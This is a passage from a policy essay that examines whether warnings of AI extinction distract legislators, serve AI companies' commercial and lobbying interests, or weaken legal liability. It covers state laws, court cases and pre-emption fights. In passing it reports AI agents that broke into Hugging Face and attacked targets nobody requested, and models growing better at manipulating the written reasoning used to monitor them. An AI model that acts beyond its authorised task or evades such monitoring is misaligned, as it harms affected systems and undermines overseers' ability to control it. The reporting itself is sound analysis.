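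Lennard's claim about convenience implies that the warnings could take pressure off the companies. Even if they did, the industry lost nearly every local vote on data centres seven weeks later. Voters who had just heard about extinction on the evening news were still willing to vote on the basis of electricity bills and land.

However, voters may never have been the people most at risk of distraction, because a ballot gives them the question, while a council speaker or committee chair chooses which questions to ask. The hearing that New York City Council's speaker called after the warnings supports Lennard's argument better, although even there someone from the AI Now Institute testified.

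Some campaigners who want the public to take AI's dangers seriously think that warnings of extinction don't hold people's attention well. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote that messages centred on extinction had not produced sustained mobilisation. They cited evidence that concern rises when people hear about closer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, and tested messages on 1,063 people. The September warnings came later and may have changed this. But if most people soon stop thinking about extinction, it is unlikely to distract them for long from present concerns such as their electricity bills, though it could still preoccupy a small number of officials.

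### A test at the level of agendas

A better study would start with legislatures, because their time is limited and they keep records of it. Researchers would count hours of hearings, bills introduced and bills passed in all fifty American states, and sort them by type of harm. They would need separate categories for extinction, ordinary malfunctions and corporate power, which the existing news counts merge or leave out. People should do at least some of the sorting. For *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) trained three graduate students to classify 208 articles from leading American newspapers, and the students agreed closely. The articles date from mid-2021 to mid-2022 and mostly emphasised AI's current effects, so the same method could also provide a baseline for news coverage before ChatGPT.

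The researchers would then need states where people heard less about extinction for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a hurricane or a sensational local trial that pushed the story off the front page. Suppose that legislatures in both groups of states spent an average of 40 hours on present harms in the year before a warning about extinction. The following year, the average rises to 50 hours in states where the warning got heavy coverage and to 60 in states where a hurricane displaced it from the news. The comparison suggests that the warning reduced the time spent on present harms by 10 hours, an effect that a simple before-and-after count would miss because the hours rose everywhere. If the two figures were reversed, the comparison would suggest that the warning had increased that time.

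Studying one episode would not be enough, because a single scandal can fill a legislature's calendar. The researchers could combine the warnings of March and May 2023 with those of September 2026, and compare them with months when companies released impressive models without similar warnings. This would help separate the effect of the warnings from that of AI's progress. They should decide in advance how long to wait for effects, because a hearing can follow a headline within weeks, while a law or a research grant may take two years.

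An experiment could add the trade-off that Hoes and Gilardi's ratings lacked. Researchers would give legislative staff a briefing on either extinction or an unrelated subject, equal in length, and ask them to divide 100 hours of hearings among a dozen AI topics. Staff who gave extinction ten hours would have to take them from other topics, perhaps facial recognition or self-driving cars.

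## Whether AI companies gain from warnings of catastrophe

AI companies could benefit from fear of their own products in three ways. Warnings could serve as advertising, lead to rules that burden smaller rivals, and give the companies access to government if worried officials ask them to help write the rules. A company's actions are better evidence here than guesses about its sincerity.

| Mechanism | Conduct it predicts | Evidence against it |
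|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Companies warn around launches and share sales, and give up little | Warnings cost them customers or money |
| Access | Companies propose rules based on their own practices, checked by people they choose | Companies back inspectors who can overrule them |
| Burden on rivals | Large companies support expensive rules that bind everyone | They fight such rules, or the rules exempt small companies |

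### Licences, and what the companies did next

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency that could grant and revoke licences for AI development above a certain capability level. This is still the best evidence that companies wanted rules to burden their rivals, since developers who couldn't get a licence would be kept out. But Altman also asked the senators to spare smaller companies and open-source developers.

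In Europe, however, OpenAI lobbied for lighter regulation. In June 2023 *Time* published documents showing that the company had urged European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk, a category that carries heavy obligations under the EU's AI Act. The month before, Altman had said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply, but he retracted the statement within days. A company that wanted expensive rules to protect it from competitors would have welcomed these. By May 2025 Altman had also turned against licensing in the United States, telling another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous".

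SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risk that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, tested whether companies that warned of catastrophe would accept specific rules. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut the models down. Of the three companies whose heads had signed the extinction statement, OpenAI and Google opposed the bill. Anthropic first asked legislators to drop a proposed state agency and to limit the state's power to enforce the law before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of the changes it wanted, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill.

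In late 2026, critics again raised Anthropic's past lobbying against stricter rules. A spokesperson replied that the company's view of regulating before harm occurs had changed, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic推迟下一代AI模型训练至明年1月 呼吁立法限制AI自我进化* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's. The change was public by June, when Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the transparency laws Anthropic had favoured were no longer enough.

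### Laws that start at $500 million

The state laws that passed are narrower than SB 1047. The Paypers, a payments-industry publication, summarised the New York and California laws in November 2026, and the law firm Morrison Foerster described the Illinois law in July.

| Law | Whom the main duties bind | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days |
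| RAISE Act, New York, from January 2027 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| SB 315, Illinois, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

Anthropic endorsed SB 53. OpenAI did not, and asked Newsom to count companies that followed federal or European standards as complying with California's. Both companies welcomed the RAISE Act when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after she had persuaded legislators to agree to soften it. The amendments cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company just at the law's revenue threshold.

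Safety rules tend to favour large companies when there is no such threshold, because much of the cost is fixed. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that a company without a quality-management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up for a high-risk AI product, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. At the top of that range, setting it up would take a third of a year's revenue for a company earning €1 million, but less than 0.1 per cent for one earning €500 million. The estimate concerns products such as hiring software. A safety programme for frontier models would surely cost more, but its fixed costs would also take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue.

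The $500 million revenue threshold removes most of that disadvantage, since a company that crosses it can afford a compliance department. Its main weakness is in safety, because a new laboratory with billions from investors and nothing yet to sell could train a very capable model while escaping the heaviest duties. SB 1047 would have covered such a laboratory because it took the cost of training into account.

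### Campaign money

AI companies and their investors have funded both sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It named Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, as the first candidate it would oppose. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want safeguards on AI.

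If safety laws benefited the market leaders, the president of OpenAI would have had no reason to help fund a campaign against them. Anthropic's donation is harder to interpret because it fits both the suspicion that the company wants rules that suit it and the simpler explanation that its leaders are frightened. In these initial contributions, at least five times as much money went to opposing strict rules as to supporting them.

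### The warnings of September 2026

OpenAI published its own warning two days before Jacob Coxon's resignation, from which people usually date the September alarm. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote on 6 September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

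OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only three days before Pachocki's essay, as The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. On the day of the essay, OpenAI reported that its researchers were getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day of their own. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, noticed a circularity in the essay, since Pachocki's strongest reason for building smarter models quickly was the need for defences against other AI.

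TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) reports that Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September, after three years of work on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, reports that he wanted the companies to coordinate and did not want safety decisions left to them alone.

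On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. And the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet's hardware. His plan had three steps:

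1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the same sort of access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, including a way of checking that everyone complies.

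Altman and Musk both responded favourably, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, advised to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Vice President JD Vance said that AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them". TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* reported his remark alongside the observation that nobody seemed willing to slow down.

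### Sincere alarm, marketing or capture

The case for reading the warnings as marketing rests mainly on their timing, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and OpenAI had a new model to sell. Lennard also argued that the people who profit from the AI boom are probably the same people who would profit from investment in AI safety. But the warnings made poor advertisements. Pachocki wrote that models were getting better at manipulating their own written reasoning, which OpenAI relies on to catch misbehaviour. A bank choosing a model to handle its accounts would be unlikely to find that attractive. The sales talk in Amodei's essay is mostly in the opening, where he says that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Mowshowitz (2026), who takes the risk of extinction seriously, complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei always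 feels obliged to begin this way.

Advertising a model's danger can also backfire. After Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026, a US government export-control order led the company to suspend customers' access to them. Domino and Weedon (2026) write in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that officials feared someone could bypass the safeguards and use the models for cyberattacks. Anthropic disputed this, and the government later lifted the restrictions.

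Karpf (2026) makes the best case for capture in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, while granting that Amodei means what he says. He argues that every part of the plan would help Anthropic, which was already leading the race and wanted the government to require testing that it already did. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He had also dismissed the idea of a pause in 2023, arguing that models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. That argument is reasonable, but he came to support slowing down only once Anthropic was ahead.

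Which AI companies gain from a slowdown depends on which ones have to slow down. If they all do, they keep roughly their current positions. If only the leaders do, the others catch up, which would suit Musk, whose company was using the least computing power of five leading developers at the end of 2025. Huang would lose sales in either case. Each man's position matches his company's interest, but companies have so many possible interests that one could have said the same if the two men had taken different positions.

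The proposal for companies to agree on limits deserves more suspicion than it has received. Competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, because such agreements hurt customers and reduce the pressure on the rivals to compete. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need the government's help. If a regulator set the limit and could tighten it, the companies would be less likely to form a cartel than if they negotiated the limit themselves.

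Karpf especially doubts evaluators with desks at Anthropic. Banks have supervisors on site because the government requires it and can fine them. Without similar government powers over AI companies, he expects the evaluators to end up like the accountants at Arthur Andersen, who approved Enron's books, or to apply for much better-paid jobs at the company they are supposed to check. METR's later work supports him in part. In November, METR published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as before, largely because the company was using its own AI for research. That finding was awkward for a company calling for restraint, so METR was not simply repeating Anthropic's views. But 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered important, saying it was commercially sensitive.

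### What happened to the shares

On Monday 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei's essay, Nvidia's shares closed 3.3 per cent lower and AMD's 4 per cent lower, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). The fall isn't evidence about motives, though people on both sides cited it as such. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded that day, so the investors who lost money owned shares in other companies, chiefly the laboratories' chip suppliers.

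Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, reports that shares in some of the laboratories' backers rose during the morning. Alphabet gained almost 2 per cent and Microsoft 1.6 per cent, while Amazon fell by about 1.6 per cent. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, said that if progress slowed, the cloud companies could stop building data centres and collect the income from those they had. On that view, a slowdown would benefit the companies at the centre of the concentrated-power critique. Luria also doubted that any slowdown was happening, since no laboratory had announced that it would stop training.

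The overall fall was small and had other causes. The Nasdaq index lost 0.56 per cent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026), on a day when oil prices were rising and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates.

A more direct test came on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation and announced steps Anthropic would take by itself. The company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 per cent when the market opened.

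This is the clearest sign so far that an AI company can gain from caution. Investors may have liked the company's prudence, or taken the announcement as a hint about how strong the next model would be. They may also have been relieved that the delay was so short, or have been reacting to rumours that Anthropic's AI had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Anthropic did lose time, but smaller experiments continued and would recover some of it. Amodei also wanted a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop the next one, while Anthropic's own trial would last 14 days. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI thought both periods were too short.

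The warnings did not win Anthropic the goodwill of people who fear extinction. Shortly before the share sale, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. On the day trading began, more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside its offices to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. They were using the fear of extinction to subject a company to scrutiny, whereas according to the concentrated-power critique, that fear deflects scrutiny from companies.

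### OpenAI's dismissals in October

A month after Pachocki's essay, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported on the dispute in October 2026. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

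The three researchers reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, all three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers sent and what the policies said. A company may legitimately protect some secrets, including details that would help someone steal a model. But by both sides' accounts, OpenAI decides what its employees may tell an outside evaluator. Pachocki had asked for independent auditors to enforce safety standards. An auditor with legal powers could have demanded the information, so no employee would have had to guess how much to share. The dismissals suggest that OpenAI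 prefers warnings it can control, though they are poor evidence that its own warnings were insincere.

### Setting the agenda and writing the rules

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 specialists in AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) and found that regulatory capture can involve more than lobbyists drafting laws. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing what officials regard as the problem and which solutions they consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying over a particular text, and seven mentioned officials' deference to people of high status. These are the opinions of a small group and not measurements of influence, but distinguishing between these kinds of influence helps to explain a record that otherwise looks contradictory.

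As a form of agenda-setting, executives' warnings seem to have worked. Altman's testimony made licensing a serious subject in Washington. Less than three weeks after Amodei's essay, executives signed voluntary safety standards at the White House. When legislators drafted binding rules, the companies mostly tried to make them less demanding. OpenAI did so in Brussels, and OpenAI, Google and, at first, Anthropic did so in Sacramento. The specialists Wei and colleagues interviewed mainly feared this kind of result: no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favours some goals over others.

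The record therefore counts against the claim that companies raise alarms to burden smaller rivals. The main evidence for that claim is Altman's licensing proposal, which he later abandoned. The largest companies mostly fought the costly rules, and the laws that passed leave small developers largely alone. The evidence that warnings work as advertising is mixed. Anthropic's shares rose one morning, but a product was suspended and there was a good deal of hostile publicity.

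The claim that companies gain access has the most support, and some of that support is in the laws themselves. California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks but let the developers write them. Pachocki proposed basing mandatory standards on documents such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Domino and Weedon describe such documents as a form of soft influence, which they call "cultural capture", because companies choose which dangers to name and measure, and everyone else then adopts their vocabulary. A framework that covers bioweapons and cyberattacks in detail may not mention the people who label the data. Independent audits can make a developer keep the promises in its framework, but an auditor who only checks compliance has no say in what those promises should be.

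## Whether the existential-risk framing weakens legal liability

California and New York let AI companies write their own safety frameworks. A lawsuit gives companies less control, because the injured person decides when to bring it and a judge or jury decides whether the company did wrong. Critics say that talk of extinction helps companies avoid lawsuits. Their argument has three steps:

1. People who speak of AI as an agent lose sight of the company that built or used it.
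2. People who treat AI's harms as a future problem come to think that present law doesn't cover them.
3. Legislators fill the supposed gap with a safety regime, which replaces duties that companies already owe.

Domino and Weedon illustrate the first step with the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Reuters wrote of a "rogue" agent and the BBC of "out-of-control AI". The outside investigators had ruled governance beyond their scope, but they still described several human decisions that contributed. OpenAI later acknowledged that an internal team had noticed an agent from the experiment reaching the internet in May. A lawyer suing OpenAI would care more about that acknowledgement than about anything the agent did, because it suggests the company had notice. Domino and Weedon argue that when people locate a risk inside the model, managing it becomes a job for the laboratories' own experts,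 and few people ask who owes the victims a remedy.

Tobias Osborne, a physicist at Leibniz University Hannover, told Business Insider in January 2026 that companies posing as guardians against catastrophe get treated as "national-security actors rather than product vendors, which dilutes liability". He wanted governments to apply the product-liability and duty-of-care laws they already have. In April 2023, a month before the statement on AI extinction risk, the Justice Department's civil rights division, the Federal Trade Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had jointly said that their existing powers covered automated systems. Lina Khan, who then ran the FTC, said "there is no AI exemption to the laws on the books".

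In October 2026, Gebru accused executives of lobbying for self-regulation so that nobody could hold them "liable through existing laws" (quoted in Goodman).

The third step has precedents in American law. In 1957 private insurers would not fully cover a nuclear disaster, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what the industry must pay for one accident. Medical devices are a closer comparison. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a catheter burst in his artery, and the Supreme Court held that federal approval of the device barred his claims under state law. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a patient sue over an approved drug. Congress had forbidden states to add requirements for devices but had written no such clause for prescription drugs.

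A safety regime ends liability only if legislators write it to do so or judges interpret it that way. The same risk applies to the AI Now Institute's proposal to make companies prove their products safe before sale, which resembles the approval process that blocked the patient's lawsuit in *Riegel*. A law based on that proposal would need a clause preserving people's right to sue.

### What an injured person has to prove

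Most American injury law comes from the states, and most of it is much older than AI. These are the main claims:

| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Common difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the injury | The evidence of carelessness is in the company's files |
| Product liability | A defective design or a missing warning caused the injury; under strict liability, carelessness is irrelevant | Courts have often treated software as a service, and text as speech |
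| Discrimination | The employer or lender meant to discriminate, or used a method that shut out a protected group without a good business reason | Applicants can't see how the software scored other people |
| Copyright | The company copied a protected work without permission | The company can answer that its copying was fair use |

One way to judge reasonable care is to compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Suppose a $1 million test would remove a one-in-1,000 chance of a $5 billion loss. The expected saving is $5 million, so skipping the test is careless. But the victim has to find out that the company could have run the test. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) calls this an impossible burden when the relevant decisions are hidden inside a few laboratories.

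Statistics can help prove a discrimination case. If hiring software passes 60 of every 100 white applicants and 30 of every 100 Black applicants, Black applicants pass at half the white rate. American agencies have long treated a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign. The employer can then try to show that the method picks better workers.

Internet companies also have their own defence in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects a website from liability for what other people post on it. A chatbot composes its own replies, so it is doubtful that they count as other people's words.

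A judge can decide any of these claims without an opinion on whether AI will cause extinction.

### What companies have argued in court

Air Canada made the clearest attempt to blame the software. Its chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, but the airline then refused to pay it. A tribunal in British Columbia understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, the tribunal rejected that idea and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars. Under a California law in effect from January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself against a claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

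Calling AI an agent can even help claimants. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* compares two ways of judging an AI agent's actions. A court could ask whether a human who took the same actions would have broken the law, or legislators could give AI agents legal duties. Under either approach, a court could find that the agent acted wrongfully and hold the company running it liable, much as employers are liable for their employees' wrongful acts.

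*Mobley v. Workday* shows how old law can apply to the maker of a tool as well as its user. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's screening software and been rejected every time. Workday replied that the employers made the decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally but let Mobley pursue the claim that its software had shut out protected groups. She held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent because they had allegedly given it part of the job of choosing among applicants. She wrote that treating software differently from human decision-makers "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

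In May 2025 Lin let the age claim go forward as a nationwide collective action, which other rejected applicants over 40 could join. Workday said employers using its tools had rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to accept that argument at such an early stage. She let most of the claims proceed and treated the app as a product insofar as Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. In January 2026 Character.AI and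 Google agreed to settle this and similar lawsuits, a settlement Demand Progress notes in its *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026). No jury decided whether the design was defective, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August for negligence and defective design. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and that the company cut short its safety testing to release a model ahead of a rival. OpenAI denied causing his death, saying that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times. It also invoked Section 230. The case has already had an effect outside court, as California's new chatbot law is known as Adam's Law. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy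 shift* (Forlini, 2026) describes OpenAI negotiating over the law.

The largest sum came from Anthropic, whose chief executive often warns of catastrophe. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training a model on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but downloading millions of pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books, and Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September. Trade groups that supported Anthropic had warned an appeal court that the class action threatened the AI industry and American competitiveness.

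The companies' main defences were that someone else made the decision, that a chatbot's words are speech, that the user broke the rules, and that copying was fair use. None of these depends on AI being an existential risk. The trade groups came closest to arguing from high stakes, but they warned about losing to foreign competitors. These are only a few prominent cases, and published rulings would not show whether the framing had persuaded a regulator to leave a complaint alone or a lawyer to turn a client away.

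Warnings of catastrophe may make lawsuits harder for AI companies to defend. Negligence depends partly on what a company could have foreseen, and recklessness usually means ignoring a known danger. If an AI agent shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital's lawyers would surely quote Jakub Pachocki's essay, in which OpenAI's chief scientist said that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough. But the warning would need to match the injury. A prediction about swarms of hacking agents would be weak evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen its chatbot harming an unhappy teenager.

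The clearest recent retreat from enforcement was unrelated to concerns about extinction. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases about practices that exclude a protected group without intent to discriminate, on the grounds that such cases undermine merit. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had supported Mobley's case a year earlier. People in his position can still sue, but they are unlikely to get federal support.

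Europe's main retreat on AI liability also came when extinction risk was getting less attention. In February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have helped injured people obtain evidence from companies. A separate directive remained in place, and from 9 December 2026 it treats software as a product under strict liability rules.

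### Bills that would protect developers from claims

The best evidence for the critics is an Illinois bill, SB 3444. According to the official summary in the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), the bill would shield the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms" if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that OpenAI supported the bill, and that critical harms meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

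Under that approach, a developer whose carelessness killed 99 people would owe $495 million if courts awarded $5 million for each death. If the same carelessness killed one more person, the developer would owe nothing, provided that its safety documents were on its website. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the approach "pretty indefensible". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities doesn't usually depend on the defendant's state of mind.

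OpenAI said that the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses have the technology. Critics predict this exchange in the third step of their argument, where a company gets immunity for a safety plan it wrote itself. But SB 3444 doesn't show that fear of extinction won OpenAI anything. The bill was still in committee in the spring, and in July Illinois enacted its audit law, SB 315. Anthropic, which talks about catastrophe at least as much as OpenAI does, called SB 3444 a "get-out-of-jail-free card". It backed another bill that would have made developers liable when their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

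Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction have supported limits on developers' legal liability. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed the RISE Act, which would protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed their training data and testing methods. Doctors and lawyers who relied on the AI would keep their existing duties to patients and clients. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* reports that the AI Futures Project, which wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, had advised Lummis's office and "tentatively" endorsed the bill. One of the group's reservations was that a company could keep its secrets by accepting liability. Giving up some lawsuits in exchange for information may be a good trade for people whose priority is to learn what laboratories are building, but the injured people who would lose those lawsuits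 had no say in it.

California legislators dropped new liability provisions from an AI safety law but left existing liability in place. SB 1047 would have made developers liable in some circumstances, though the Institute for Law & AI had argued that it didn't go far enough, because a developer that took the listed precautions could avoid paying for the harm. After Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, introduced SB 53 and promoted it with the words "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. An injured Californian can still sue for negligence. The industry defeated additional liability that people worried about catastrophe had asked for.

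### The fight over pre-emption

Pre-emption could weaken liability more than any of these shields. If a federal law overrides state AI laws, people lose any rights those laws gave them, and state attorneys general can no longer sue under those laws.

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have put safety duties on frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. Its most disputed provision, reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would have barred states for three years from regulating how anyone develops AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes this ban as narrower than the ten-year moratorium that the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, because states could still regulate how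 people use AI.

More than 100 organisations, including the AI Now Institute, replied in the letter of 18 June, published by Demand Progress, that the line between developing AI and using it would not hold. If a state forbids software that denies loans because of race, a lender's supplier may have to retrain its model to comply, and can then say that the state is regulating development. An attorney general with a small budget might never bring the case. "Preemption does not have to win in court to win," they wrote. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states made the same prediction, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption*. The ACLU warned that states could lose privacy and anti-discrimination rules as well as AI safety laws.

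The letter counts against the view that fear of catastrophe and concern for present harms pull in opposite directions. Its signatories cite biased hiring, chatbots that pushed children towards suicide, and help with chemical and biological weapons. They include the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group whose chief executive praised the draft's attention to loss of control but told Roll Call that it did not justify blocking the states. In *Congress Should Do Something*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2026) similarly called the draft the best federal safety framework so far but harmful overall as written, because of its pre-emption clause.

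The critics' third step still has some support here. The draft's defenders presented it mainly as a way to turn the states' frontier-safety laws into national ones, so the risk of catastrophe was part of their case for pre-emption. That case persuaded some people. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a forum post addressed to readers worried about AI, judged the draft the best-drafted federal bill to date. In September, Senate negotiators prepared a similar exchange. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the Senate negotiators' draft would give AI companies a duty of care and override state laws.

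Anthropic's confidential draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, would also have pre-empted some state AI laws, and it would have let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of very large harm, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that safety advocates widely criticised the bill, and argues that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. Much as Gebru would expect, a company that had warned of catastrophe for years was using the subject to propose a law that suited it, although the bill's critics included the people who fear catastrophe most.

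By December the exchange had lost support. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that none of the three serious frontier bills in Congress would pre-empt stronger state laws. One of them was a revised bill from Trahan, who had co-sponsored the June draft.

### Safety campaigners who want more liability

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model state law published in July 2026, would make AI developers more liable for catastrophes. This is evidence against the claim that existential-risk advocates want to shield companies. The act would treat building frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. A developer whose model caused a catastrophe would be liable however careful it had been, and could not argue in its defence that the model had acted autonomously. One of the act's findings is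 that every such catastrophe results from decisions by the people who "designed, trained, and released" the model. This finding matches DAIR's 2023 statement about people and corporations, even though Gebru and her co-authors had attacked the institute's pause letter.

Compared with other proposals, the model law differs most sharply from SB 3444, which uses nearly the same thresholds to reach the opposite result:

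| Proposal | Harm covered | When the developer is liable |
|---|---|---|
| SB 3444, Illinois | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Only if it was reckless or acted intentionally, or had not published its safety documents |
| Future of Life Institute's model law | At least 100 deaths or 500 serious injuries, major disruption of infrastructure, or over $1 billion in damage | Whenever its frontier model caused the harm |
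| AI LEAD Act, Congress | Harm to a person or business | When, among other grounds, a lack of reasonable care caused the harm |

The institute's model law would do nothing new for Megan Garcia or Derek Mobley, since one death or one rejected application is far below the threshold. It counts deaths over any 12-month period, so a chatbot implicated in 100 separate suicides in a year could qualify. It also preserves existing claims for negligence and defective products, which addresses the fear that a new regime will replace old duties. Cloud companies would be exempt if they only supplied computing power. This exemption is reasonable in a law about who built the model, but people who blame the owners of the infrastructure will dislike it.

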